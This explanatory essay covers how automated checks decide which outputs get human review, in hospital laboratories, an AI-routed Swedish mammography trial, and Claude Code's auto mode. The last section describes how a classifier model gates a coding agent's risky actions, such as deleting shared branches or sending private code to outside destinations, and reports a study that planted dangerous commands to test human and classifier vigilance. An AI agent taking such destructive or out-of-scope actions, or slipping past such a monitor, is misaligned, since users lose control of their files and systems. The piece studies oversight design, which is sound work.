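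*Critical Decision Thresholds for Urgent Physician Notification of Point-of-Care Testing Results* concludes that several limits for bedside tests, including those for glucose and calcium, don't match the levels linked to serious outcomes. It warns that most hospitals notify doctors only once patients are at higher risk.

In all such comparisons, the patients were already receiving treatment, often because a laboratory had called. If calls about a potassium of 6.5 save lives, the death rate at 6.5 will be lower and the limit will seem less necessary than it is. Lundberg's definition also requires that an effective treatment exist, which a death rate can't show. A hospital could measure the benefit more directly by randomly assigning wards to a longer or shorter list of critical values and comparing how quickly patients receive treatment and how many die.

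## Wrong results that passed every rule

In Los Angeles in 1969, a correct result did no good because nobody read it in time. Laboratories can also release a wrong result that looks ordinary, which doctors then read promptly and act on.

### A haemolysis message that changed

When the Mayo Clinic's laboratory replaced its instruments, it kept its existing middleware rules, including the one that holds results from haemolysed samples. One new instrument reported haemolysis with a different message from the old one, and nobody had added that message to the middleware, so the rule stopped working for three tests. According to Titus, a technologist eventually noticed that the software had not held a result it should have. Titus does not report how long the fault lasted or how many patients it affected.

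Block, the laboratory's co-director, thought several distractions might have kept the team from making a thorough test plan. The laboratory was installing equipment in stages during the pandemic, and some of the people who had built the rules had left. Block also said that the new equipment's similarity to the old and the vendor's ample support created a false sense of security.

Laboratories can test middleware rules in two ways. "Dry" testing uses simulated cases, like those in the Croatian launch test, and can cover nearly every scenario without using up samples or reagents. In "wet" testing, staff order a test for a fictional patient, run a real sample through the instrument and follow the result through the whole system. Wet testing costs more and can't reproduce some scenarios.

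A simulation would probably have missed Mayo's fault because the tester supplies the haemolysis message. A tester who knew about the new instrument's message would already have updated the rule, and one who didn't would have entered the old message, which the rule still recognised. Running a haemolysed sample through the new instrument avoids this problem because the instrument sends the message it actually uses. A laboratory could therefore use simulation to check the logic and at least one real sample to check each important warning on each new instrument. Mayo has since written a procedure that sets out who tests each kind of change and how.

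Two other safeguards would have helped. The middleware could hold any result that arrives with an unfamiliar message, so that a missing entry causes extra reviews instead of missed errors. Staff could also count how often each rule holds a result. At the 1.5% rejection rate that Mayo reported for AST, 200 tests in a row without a haemolysis hold would happen by chance only about 5% of the time, so a busy laboratory could notice such a gap quickly.

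### The Immensa laboratory's false negatives

In September 2021, people in south-west England began reporting conflicting COVID-19 results. They had tested positive at home with a lateral flow test, a quick test on a plastic strip, but negative on the laboratory test meant to confirm it. Many of their samples had gone to a laboratory in Wolverhampton run by a private company, Immensa. The laboratory used PCR, a method that copies the virus's genetic material until an instrument can detect it. Immensa's staff had set the wrong threshold for how much virus counts as a positive result.

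The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) describes the incident in its *Final report of the Serious Untoward Incident investigation*. UKHSA took over the national testing programme, NHS Test and Trace, on 1 October 2021, partway through the incident. Between 2 September and 12 October, the laboratory ran 417,000 tests and reported about 9,000 positives. UKHSA had expected about 52,000, given where the samples came from, so it estimated that 43,000 results were wrongly negative. It later revised this to about 39,000. On either estimate, the laboratory missed roughly four in five infections.

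Each false negative was plausible because most people who take a COVID-19 test don't have the virus. A reviewer who saw only the result would have had no reason to question it.

The pattern was obvious in the totals. At UKHSA's expected rate, more than 1,200 of the laboratory's roughly 10,000 daily tests would have been positive. On most days fewer than 1% were, or about 100 at most. Test and Trace emailed every laboratory's positivity rate to a wide list of staff each day, but the commentary covered only turnaround times and void (unusable) tests. The operations team told investigators that positivity varied too much with the source of the samples to reveal a laboratory fault. This is a real difficulty, since routine screening of care home staff finds fewer infections than a walk-in centre for people with symptoms. But Immensa's rate also jumped to 18.9% in late September, and nobody analysed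 why.

People outside the laboratory saw the problem first. A local health protection team logged a case in Bristol on 8 September, and a council reported a similar one in Swindon five days later. On 22 and 30 September, local staff named Immensa as a possible cause. They had noticed that positivity at the Weston-super-Mare test site fell after its samples started going to Wolverhampton. The investigators found no evidence that anyone followed this up. An internal review blamed a "steadfast assumption" that the laboratories and the PCR tests could not be at fault, and the national team concentrated on the lateral flow tests. On 11 October, UKHSA traced the barcodes of conflicting samples to Immensa and suspended testing there the next day.

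Immensa's checks before launch had not prevented the error. A report dated 26 August showed complete agreement with other laboratories' results. The investigators could not tell whether that comparison was too insensitive to reveal the wrong threshold or whether staff changed the threshold afterwards, in which case no launch test could have caught it. A quality control sample containing only a little virus, just above the intended threshold, would have been a good daily check, whereas a strongly positive one might still have passed.

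Matching each person's lateral flow and PCR results and grouping the conflicts by laboratory would also have exposed the problem sooner. Investigators heard that concerns about using identifiable patient data had delayed this matching. UKHSA (2022) reports that staff now monitor laboratory performance by region every day and look for unexplained differences in positivity.

### HbA1c results that were slightly too high

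The Immensa error turned positives into negatives. A much smaller error can also do harm if many patients have results close to a diagnostic cutoff. In England, doctors can diagnose diabetes at an HbA1c of 48 mmol/mol and prediabetes at 42 to 47. If an analyser reads 5% too high, a true value of 46 is reported as 48.3.

In 2024, some HbA1c analysers made by Trinity Biotech gave results that were too high. MHRA's *Trinity Biotech Premier Hb9210™ HbA1c Analyser* (2025), a notice from the British regulator of medicines and medical devices, dates the first report to April 2024 and confirms that patients were wrongly diagnosed with diabetes and prediabetes. The affected period varied between hospitals. South Tees Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust says its tests were affected from 1 July to 22 November 2024 and that it did not learn of the problem until April 2025. In July 2025, the MHRA still had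 evidence that the bias might be continuing in some laboratories.

At least 55,000 people in England needed new tests, according to the BBC's *Error leaves 55,000 diabetes patients needing new tests*. That figure is the number recalled for retesting, as Marrington, Freedman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clinical quality in UK laboratory medicine*, though some accounts give it as the number misdiagnosed. NHS England told the BBC that type 2 diabetes diagnoses in 2024 had risen by 10,000, 4% more than expected. One woman from Hull took the maximum dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, for four months before learning that her results might have been wrong. The BBC counted 16 affected hospital trusts, and Healthcare Management's *NHSE reveals 18 trusts with flawed diabetes tests* later listed 18.

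The best figures on wrong diagnoses come from Luton and Dunstable Hospital, which invited more than 11,000 people for a repeat test, and about three-quarters came. Westgard QC's *PFLM Response to HbA1c bias review* (2026), written by specialists who worked on the incident, reports that 45% of the repeat results differed from the first by more than the method's tolerance. Diagnoses changed from diabetes to prediabetes for 21% of patients, and from prediabetes to normal for another 21%. If both percentages refer to everyone retested, about 3,500 people at this hospital had received too serious a diagnosis.

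The manufacturer found several causes, which are summarised in *Mass Diabetes Diagnoses in the UK* (Freeman, 2026). One part of the sampling probe could carry blood from one sample to the next, and some analysers were not in the best condition. The calibrators, which are materials with stated values that laboratories use to set an instrument's scale, had also shifted. Every batch had met the manufacturer's specification, but older batches tended towards the low end of the permitted range and newer ones towards the high end. If the specification allowed an error of 3% either way, one batch could pass at 2.5% too low and the next at 2.5% too high, and switching between them would raise every patient's result by about 5%.

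Clinicians and laboratory staff raised the first concerns. External quality assessment, in which an outside body sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results, also showed the bias. But some laboratories judged their performance against the average for other users of the same analyser. When all those analysers drift together, each one looks normal. The MHRA now advises laboratories to monitor the analyser with independent quality control material.

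The shift was also visible in patients' records. Freeman describes a spike in new diagnoses around July and August 2024, which analysts could link to the Trinity Biotech analyser once they grouped hospital trusts by equipment. NHS England's *National Diabetes Audit (NDA) HbA1c Analyser Issue Detailed Analysis File* (2026) similarly compares general practices served by affected laboratories with a control group. Specialists writing for Westgard QC think laboratories could have found the bias months earlier by tracking the average of their patients' results, which very few did.

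### Why rules for single results miss a small shift

Suppose patients' results on some test average 100, with a standard deviation of 10, and the software releases anything from 80 to 120. If the results follow a bell curve, the software holds 4.6% of them. The instrument then starts to read 3 units too high, and the software holds 5.5%. In a laboratory that runs 1,000 of these tests a day, the number held rises from about 46 to 55, which is hard to tell from ordinary variation. The software releases the other 945 results, each 3 units too high.

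Narrower limits would hold more results for review without separating wrong ones from right ones, because the shift is small compared with the differences between patients. A delta check also misses the shift if it is smaller than the change the check permits. Consistency checks miss it if both tests shift together. Each of these rules tests whether one result is believable for one patient, and 103 is as believable as 100.

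### Quality control samples

Staff know what the instrument should report for a quality control sample, so differences between patients don't affect the check. In statistical quality control, they first measure the control material many times to find its average and standard deviation, then plot each new value against them. One common rule rejects a value more than three standard deviations from the average. Another raises an alarm when ten values in a row fall on the same side of the average.

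If the instrument in the example measures the control material with a standard deviation of 2, a shift of 3 units is 1.5 standard deviations, whereas it was only 0.3 for a single patient. Each control value still has only about a 7% chance of breaking the three-standard-deviation rule. Ten values in a row will fall on the same side of the mean about half the time, compared with 0.2% of the time when the instrument is stable. Collecting ten values takes five days at two a day.

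Westgard, whose name many laboratories use for these rules, based an objection to autoverification on this comparison. Westgard QC's *Taking Autoverification to the Next Level*, an essay from around the start of 2004, calls rules that check patient data "not as powerful as statistical QC rules". Manufacturers had told Westgard that many laboratories ran controls in the morning, repeated them until the values were acceptable, and then released results automatically for the rest of the day. American regulations permitted this because they required only two controls every 24 hours. Westgard also objected to the idea that normal results need less care, pointing out that doctors were moving the glucose cutoff for diagnosis into the normal range.

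The objection is right about drift, as the example shows, but it applies less well to errors in single samples. Control material can't reveal that a nurse drew blood from the wrong patient or that one tube contains a clot, so laboratories need both kinds of check. Control material also wouldn't have exposed Mayo's fault, since the instrument was measuring haemolysis correctly.

Later guidance, such as the Croatian recommendations, makes acceptable quality control a condition of automatic release. But a laboratory that runs controls once a day can still release a day's worth of wrong results before a failed control stops it. At 1,400 tests a day, a fault that starts at a random time would affect about 700 results on average before the next control. Running controls every two hours would reduce that to about 60.

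Stopping release also does not correct results that have already gone out. After a failure, staff need to retest earlier patient samples, back to the last point when they know the instrument was working. Freeman lists the lack of such retesting as a possible contributor to the HbA1c incident.

### Averages of patients' results

Patients' own results can reveal problems that arise between controls. In the example, the average of 100 patients has a standard deviation of 1, so a shift of 3 units stands out. According to Westgard's essay, the average anion gap (the difference between certain positive and negative ions in the blood) of eight patients detects problems much better than individual values do. Averages of normal results need at least 10 to 20 patients, and often 100 or more.

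Dong, Meng and colleagues, in *Comparative study on the quality control effectiveness of AI-PBRTQC and traditional PBRTQC*, trace the method to Hoffman in 1965. They tested a version that updates after every patient:

new average = λ × latest result + (1 − λ) × previous average

The weight λ sets how quickly the average responds. With λ = 0.02, the average moves halfway to a new level (1.5 of the 3 units in the example) after about 34 results. A larger λ makes the average respond sooner, but also makes it react more to unusual patients. Laboratories usually leave out extreme results so that a few very sick people don't move the average.

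In Dong's laboratory in Xi'an, the cholesterol average triggered an alarm on 19 September 2022, three days before the control samples showed a significant bias. The cause was a bottle of reagent that had been open too long. The laboratory did not replace the reagent until 31 October, so the three days' notice made little practical difference.

False alarms are the main obstacle. With conventional settings, the false positive rate for cholesterol ranged from 22% to 42%. Software that used data on biological variation to choose which results to include reduced it to between 0% and 9%. The study covered only nine real problems across six tests, too few to show how reliably either version would detect future problems.

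A patient average can also move because the patients have changed. If a kidney clinic sends all its samples on Tuesday morning, average creatinine will rise even if the instrument has no fault. Test and Trace had a similar difficulty with positivity rates. A laboratory can reduce the problem by averaging similar patients separately, although a shift takes longer to detect in smaller groups.

### Counting failed delta checks

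Yilmaz and colleagues deal with differences between patients by comparing each person with their own previous result. Their method, the "moving percentage of failed delta checks", works as follows for creatinine:

1. The software finds the patient's last result from the past year. It skips patients who have none.
2. A rise of more than 19% scores +1, a fall of more than 19% scores −1, and anything smaller scores 0.
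3. The software adds up the scores for the latest 20 patients and divides by 20. Eight rises and one fall, for example, give +35%.
4. It raises an alarm when the figure reaches +35% or −30% three times in a row.

Individual delta checks failed in 17% of comparisons at this Turkish hospital, even with no known fault. When the instruments are stable, rises and falls partly cancel out. An instrument that starts reading high produces more rises and fewer falls, so the failures are informative when taken together, even though each one means little by itself.

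The researchers divided a week's 5,484 results into 55 batches and introduced a 15% error into each batch, once upwards and once downwards. The method missed 4 of the 55 upward errors and none of the downward ones, for an overall sensitivity of 96%. Half the time, it detected the error within 18 minutes, after about 34 affected patients for upward errors and 29 for downward ones. The average delay was longer, at 41 minutes for upward errors and 63 for downward ones, partly because few samples arrive at night.

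Eight of the 55 batches also set off an alarm with no error added. That is slightly more than one false alarm a day for a single test, so a laboratory that monitored 20 tests this way might get more than 20 a day. The researchers tested the alarm limits on the same week of data they had used to choose them, which probably makes the results look better than they would in another week.

The simulated error affected all four of the laboratory's analysers at once. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that a fault in one analyser would be harder to detect. If the analysers share the work equally, only about five of the latest 20 patients would have a wrong result. Even if all five scored +1, they would add 25 percentage points, so the alarm would depend on rises among the other patients. Running the method separately for each analyser would avoid this problem, but the researchers have not tested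 that.

An error of 15% is also three times the hypothetical 5% in the HbA1c example, and the study did not test smaller errors. Slow drift is even harder to detect. Half of the comparisons went back 14 days or less, so once a fault had lasted two weeks, about half of the previous results would contain the same error and those patients would appear unchanged. Comparing an average with a fixed target avoids this problem. Neither method replaces control samples, and the Turkish hospital uses its new method only as a supplement.

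When an alarm occurs there, the software texts three laboratory specialists. The one on duty sorts the recent results by analyser, which takes about five minutes, and runs a control sample if one analyser looks suspicious. This makes a named person responsible for responding. For the HbA1c incident, by contrast, Freeman lists a lack of clear responsibility for stopping tests after someone had reported an error. Test and Trace's staff received Immensa's positivity rate every day, but nobody had to explain it.

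## Swedish breast screening: an AI risk score decides how many doctors look

A laboratory's autoverification rules determine whether anyone looks at a result before it goes out. In a large Swedish breast screening trial, software determined only whether one radiologist or two would read each mammogram, so no woman got an all-clear from software alone. The researchers then followed the women for two years and counted the cancers that screening had not found. Laboratories can rarely check the results they release in this way.

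### Two readers for every mammogram

In most organised European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. If either suspects cancer, a consensus meeting usually decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains. Some programmes keep the two readings independent, but in the Skåne region, where the trial took place, the second radiologist can see the first one's conclusion.

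The second reading finds few extra cancers for the time it takes. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. That is one extra cancer for about every 2,270 second readings, which take about 45 hours at their assumed rate of 50 mammograms an hour. Nearly all of that time goes on women who don't have cancer. If software could identify the mammograms most likely to show cancer, a programme could reserve the second reading for those.

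### How the score routed mammograms

The MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) trial used a commercial program, Transpara, that gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination scored 1 to 9, and two read each examination scored 10. The program also flagged examinations scored above 9.8, roughly the top 1%, and radiologists had instructions to recall the women concerned unless the finding was an obvious false positive.

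Radiologists could see the score of every examination. For scores of 8 and above, the program could also mark suspicious areas on the image. The radiologist read the image without the marks first, then turned them on before finishing. This table shows what happened to the first 39,996 women in the AI group:

| AI score | Radiologists | AI information shown | Examinations | Cancers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
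| 1–7 | One | Score | 30,464 | 6 |
| 8–9 | One | Score and marks | 6,351 | 30 |
| 10 | Two | Score and marks | 2,875 | 208 |
| No score | Two | None | 306 | 0 |

The examinations that got two readers because of their score made up 7% of the total but contained 85% of the cancers found. The 490 examinations scored above 9.8 contained 136 cancers. Using one reader for the other 93% might therefore miss few additional cancers. Over the roughly 53,000 women who eventually joined the AI group, a second reader would be expected to find about 23 extra cancers. If those were spread across the scores like the cancers in the table, only three or four would be in examinations scored 1 to 9. The true number is probably somewhat higher, because a cancer that one radiologist overlooks may also be harder for software to detect.

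When the program failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination as usual. The Mayo Clinic's middleware had no similar safeguard when its new instrument sent an unfamiliar haemolysis message.

The program's maker had calibrated the scores so that each would be given to about a tenth of examinations. In Sweden only 7.2% scored 10, so fewer women had two readers than expected from the calibration. A cutoff set on other people's data can send a different share of a deployer's own outputs to review than expected, which is easy to check before launch.

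### What the trial found

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the hospital's image system randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. Neither the women nor the staff who took the images knew which group a woman was in. The radiologists knew, and rolled a die before each session to decide which group's images they would read.

At a planned safety check after 80,000 women, the researchers could have stopped the trial if the AI group's detection rate had fallen to 3 cancers per 1,000. The rate was 6.1, against 5.1 in the control group. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) later reported detection and workload for the whole trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and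 colleagues, 2026) reported the main result. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years if no further screening is due.

| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
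| Interval cancers (calculated from the rates) | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The AI group's sensitivity is 338 out of 420, because screening detected 338 cancers and another 82 were interval cancers. The higher sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), and false alarms did not rise meaningfully.

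Radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings, compared with 44.3% fewer at the interim check. This reduction follows almost directly from the rule. If 92% of examinations get one reading and 8% get two, the total falls by 46%, and consensus meetings account for the difference. The reduction would have been much the same if the scores had been useless, as would a laboratory's pass rate. Nobody measured the time saved, but Lång and colleagues estimate it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work for the first 80,000 women.

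The trial took place in one country with one AI system and one make of mammography machine. The radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez raised these limits in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), and added that the readers had moderate to high experience. Their experience matters most for single reading, which the trial restricted to radiologists with more than two years' experience.

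### Interval cancers as a count of misses

A laboratory that releases a wrong result usually doesn't find out. But when breast screening misses a cancer, the woman will often notice a lump, see a doctor and get a diagnosis, which goes into a cancer registry. The registry therefore records missed cancers even if nobody suspected the original reading was wrong. Audits of released outputs, such as rereading a random sample, depend by contrast on a second reader, who may overlook the same thing.

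Some interval cancers grew after the mammogram or were invisible on it, so they are not reading errors. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which 20% to 30% of interval cancers had left highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram. On that estimate, 19 to 28 of the control group's 93 interval cancers had left such signs. Randomisation should make the others about equally common in both groups, so a difference between the groups can still show whether one method misses more cancers.

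The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.41; 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more). Before the trial, the researchers had decided to accept the new method only if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, which they narrowly did. The trial is therefore good evidence that halving the readings did not greatly increase the misses, but only weak evidence that it reduced them. The revised rules at Zhongshan Hospital also halved the review work, but they more than doubled the misses, and nobody appears to have set a limit on extra misses in advance.

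The number of interval cancers, those that appear between screenings, also understates how many cancers screening misses. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than screening in the control group, but was followed by only 11 fewer interval cancers. If every extra cancer would otherwise have surfaced within two years, the control group should have had far more interval cancers than it did. Chance may explain part of the gap. Some of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden until the next screening, and finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those, known as overdiagnosis, exposes women to treatment they don't need.

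The types of cancer offer some reassurance. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, and each group had three low-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts, the type most likely to be harmless. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, interprets the extra cancers as a real benefit. But Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that none of the trial's three main analyses had overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer as an endpoint. Results from the next screening round should help show whether there was overdiagnosis, because cancers found early in the AI group should be missing from that round.

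Counting misses this way is slow and requires a very large number of women. Fewer than two in 1,000 had an interval cancer, so the researchers needed about 100,000 participants. The result appeared three years after the last one joined, and software changes faster than that. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7 of a screening program, apparently the one used in the trial, with version 2.1. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but it did no better on interval cancers (44.5%, compared with 45.0%). The Swedish team is storing the trial's mammograms so that it can run later versions on them. This will show how a new version would route the images, but not how radiologists would respond to its scores and marks.

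### Did the routing or the marks find the extra cancers?

In the trial, Transpara determined the number of readers and also influenced what they noticed, through its scores and marks. Neither happened in the control group, so the trial measured their combined effect. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed more groups, for example one in which the score determined the number of readers but nobody saw it, and another in which two radiologists read every image with the marks.

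The number of readers alone is unlikely to explain the extra cancers found, because no examination in the AI group routinely got more readers than it would have had in the control group, and most got fewer. This suggests that the scores and marks helped. But routing also changed how the radiologists worked. They read high-risk images from a separate list, knowing that about one in 14 showed cancer, and had far fewer readings to do overall. Either change could have made them more attentive.

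Lång and colleagues intended the scores to bias radiologists, making them less ready to recall a woman with a low score and more suspicious of a high one. The risk is that a reader who trusts the score may overlook a cancer that the program has scored low. Sánchez describes experiments in which readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. The readers in MASAI did not always follow the program. They were told to recall all the women it flagged as the top 1%, except obvious false positives, but they recalled only 38.9% of them.

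Other studies suggest that the AI's marks help even when it doesn't decide how many radiologists read each mammogram. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* describes a Korean study, AI-STREAM, in a programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram. With AI support, detection rose 13.8%, from 5.01 to 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women. In a Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues cite, two radiologists with AI support found 8.1 cancers per 1,000 women on ordinary mammograms, compared with 5.7 in an earlier group screened without AI. A comparison with an earlier group is weaker evidence than a randomised trial.

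Kristina Lång said in Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the Swedish team is now running the program on the control group's images. This could partly separate the effects. Images scored 10 had two readers in both groups, so a difference in detection at that score can't come from the number of readers. Images scored 1 to 7 carried no marks, so a difference at those scores would have to come from the visible score, the single reading or the lighter workload.

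A deployer who copies only the routing should therefore not expect to catch more errors. The trial supports sending low-risk outputs to one reviewer who also gets the AI's help, but it did not test what happens without that help.

### Letting software clear normal mammograms

If radiologists find only six cancers in 30,464 low-scoring examinations, a programme might reasonably ask whether they need to read such examinations. *Deep Learning in Breast Cancer Imaging* describes a 2020 Swedish simulation of this approach, in which mammograms below a certain score went to a "no radiologist" stream.

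Clearing scores 1 to 7 automatically would have removed about two-thirds of the readings that remained in MASAI's AI group at the interim check, but it would have missed 2.5% of the cancers found. A Norwegian study of 30,724 examinations with tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography, had similar results. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) reports that sending only high-risk examinations to a radiologist could cut human readings by about 70% and miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

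Reading low-scoring images is also a poor use of scarce staff. In MASAI, radiologists found six cancers among these images, or one in about 5,000 readings. At 50 readings an hour, that is 100 hours per cancer, compared with 45 hours for each cancer that an ordinary second reader adds. Radiologists may be able to find more than six, however, since the readers in MASAI knew the scores were low and the trial's design encouraged them to recall fewer of these women.

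The most direct test so far is a Spanish study of 31,301 women, published in Nature Medicine in March 2026, which Allegretto reports on in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. The AI strategy treated an examination as normal if ScreenPoint Medical's program, Transpara, rated it low risk, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support. According to ScreenPoint's *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, every examination also had standard double reading, so researchers could compare the two strategies on the same women.

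The AI strategy cut readings by 63.6%. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, and recalls rose from 4.8% to 5.5%. That is about 31 more cancers and 220 more recalls. The increase in detection came from ordinary mammograms, while detection with tomosynthesis stayed about the same.

The strategy again combined two changes, automatic clearing and AI support on the other images, so this result doesn't show that clearing is harmless. If clearing lost five cancers and AI support found 36 new ones, the total would still rise by 31. A programme could then keep the 36 and recover some of the five by having one radiologist read the low-risk images, as in MASAI. A fair test of automatic clearing would compare it with that arrangement, which also uses AI support.

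Automatic clearing would also lose information that isn't in the image. Among MASAI's examinations with scores of 1 to 9, a quarter of the recalls (114 of 440) were for symptoms the woman had reported, such as a lump. A programme without a reader for these images would need another way to send women with symptoms for tests.

A fault in the software would also be harder to notice. If an update began scoring some cancers too low, a radiologist who still read every image might catch them. Rereading a random sample of cleared images is a weak substitute, because at MASAI's rate 1,000 of them would contain an average of 0.2 detectable cancers. Interval cancers would eventually reveal a serious fault, but perhaps only after two years. Staff could watch the daily distribution of scores for sudden shifts, much as monitoring the positivity rate could have revealed Immensa's error. But a fault that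 affected only a few subtle cancers would barely change the distribution.

A low score does not guarantee that there is no cancer, either. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway* describes a sample that researchers had enriched with cancers, in which 109 of 305 interval cancers had AI scores of 1 to 7. Radiologists had passed the same images, so automatic clearing would not have caused those misses. But it would remove any chance of a better-trained or less hurried reader finding such cancers in future.

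One reason Lång and colleagues give for keeping a person involved is that having a radiologist make the final decision satisfies existing medical law, while the legal position of software reading alone is uncertain. The Spanish researchers also call for more work on the legal and safety questions. Other fields have gone further. Sánchez describes a system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease without a specialist checking its readings. In a trial of 900 people, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, meeting the targets set for the American medicines and devices regulator, the FDA.

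The next large breast screening trial is more cautious. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a British trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites is testing whether AI can replace the second reader. The first reader would remain, so the trial tests a different cut in human review from the Spanish trial.

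## Claude Code: replacing approval prompts with an automatic check

A radiologist read every mammogram in the Swedish trial, however low its score, but most actions in Claude Code now go ahead without anyone looking. Claude Code is a coding agent, made by the AI company Anthropic, that writes software by editing files and running commands on the user's computer. It originally asked for permission before almost every change. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for many users, so a second AI model now checks the riskier actions instead.

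### Asking before every action

Reviewing an agent's finished code doesn't reveal all the damage the agent can do, because a single command can delete a database or send a password to an outside server. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) describes the original default, in which the agent stopped before every file change and command and waited for the user to approve or refuse it. This is like a laboratory holding nearly every result for review.

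Long tasks produced so many prompts that users grew tired of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reports that users accepted 93% of prompts. It describes "approval fatigue", in which people gradually stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an acceptance rate of 97%.

Many people had also stopped the prompts from appearing. About a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some point either used that setting or told Claude Code not to ask again about a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, found that automatic approval by users contributed to 80 of them. In 31, the prompt showed a command but did not make clear how it would affect the user's files.

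A user may click "don't ask again" without thinking carefully about it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), and warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue. A system that learns its rules from past approvals could therefore give standing permission for actions that a user approved out of fatigue.

### How auto mode routes an action

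Anthropic's *Permission modes* sets out the order in which Claude Code now decides. With a few exceptions, the first step that applies settles the matter:

1. The user's own rules can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. Auto mode ignores rules that would allow almost any command.
2. Actions that only read information go ahead, as do edits to files in the project folder.
3. A classifier, which is a separate AI model, checks everything else. It blocks actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own systems.

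Suppose a developer asks the agent to "clean up old branches", which are outdated lines of work in a shared code project. The deletion in this table comes from Anthropic's log of real incidents, and the other actions are invented.

| Action | What decides | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| List the branches | Read-only action | Runs |
| Run the project's tests | The user's own rule | Runs |
| Update a file in the project folder | Project edit | Runs |
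| Delete branches from the shared server | Classifier | Blocked |
| Post private code on a public website | Classifier | Blocked |

The classifier blocks the deletion because the request was vague and the developer may have meant only the copies on their own computer. The classifier never approves sending private code or passwords to an outside destination. Claude Code also never automatically approves certain deletions, such as erasing the user's entire home folder.

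When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. This needs no reviewer, like the Mayo Clinic's block on potassium results from spoiled samples. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an earlier system, built by an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro, in which a small model approved the routine 90% of actions and held anything sensitive for a person to review. Blocking saves that person's time, but it relies on the agent to find an acceptable alternative.

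If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves the action in the prompt. These limits make sense because occasional false alarms would rarely reach them. In March, Anthropic measured a false alarm rate of 0.4%. If false alarms were independent, 20 of them would take about 5,000 actions, and the chance of false alarms on any three given consecutive actions would be about one in 16 million. Repeated blocks therefore suggest a common cause. The agent may keep trying the same bad idea, or the classifier may lack information about the user's systems, which Anthropic says is the usual explanation.

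When Claude Code runs unattended, as part of an automated process, it can't fall back on showing a prompt because no one is there to answer. The original version ended the process after repeated blocks, but the current one refuses the action and lets the agent continue. Claude Code also refuses an action if the company's server returns no verdict on it.

### One planted command per session

Users could approve 97% of commands and still be reading them. If 99% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will approve 99%. To find out whether people notice the rare dangerous command, someone has to plant one, as Oosterhuis planted false values among laboratory results.

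For one study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran. Anthropic also tested the classifier on the same commands.

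| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers stopped 13.6% of the commands and the classifier stopped 89%. Using both would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, so asking people to approve everything the classifier lets through would have added very little. The testers also approved 85% of the commands that the classifier blocked. This is a concern for the fallback to manual approval, where users see the actions that the classifier has just been blocking. These prompts are rarer than those in the study and follow a run of blocks, so users may read them more carefully, but the study did not test this.

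People stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed level. Fatigue is a likely explanation, but Anthropic does not report whether it randomized when each tester saw the dangerous command. If it did not, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been people who clicked quickly from the start.

The setting limits what the result shows about developers at work. The company that makes the product ran the study, and its testers had no code of their own to lose. A developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. But the danger was obvious, which also helped the classifier, and people would presumably miss even more of the subtle cases. The comparison covers only sensitivity, so it doesn't show how many safe commands the testers or the classifier would have stopped.

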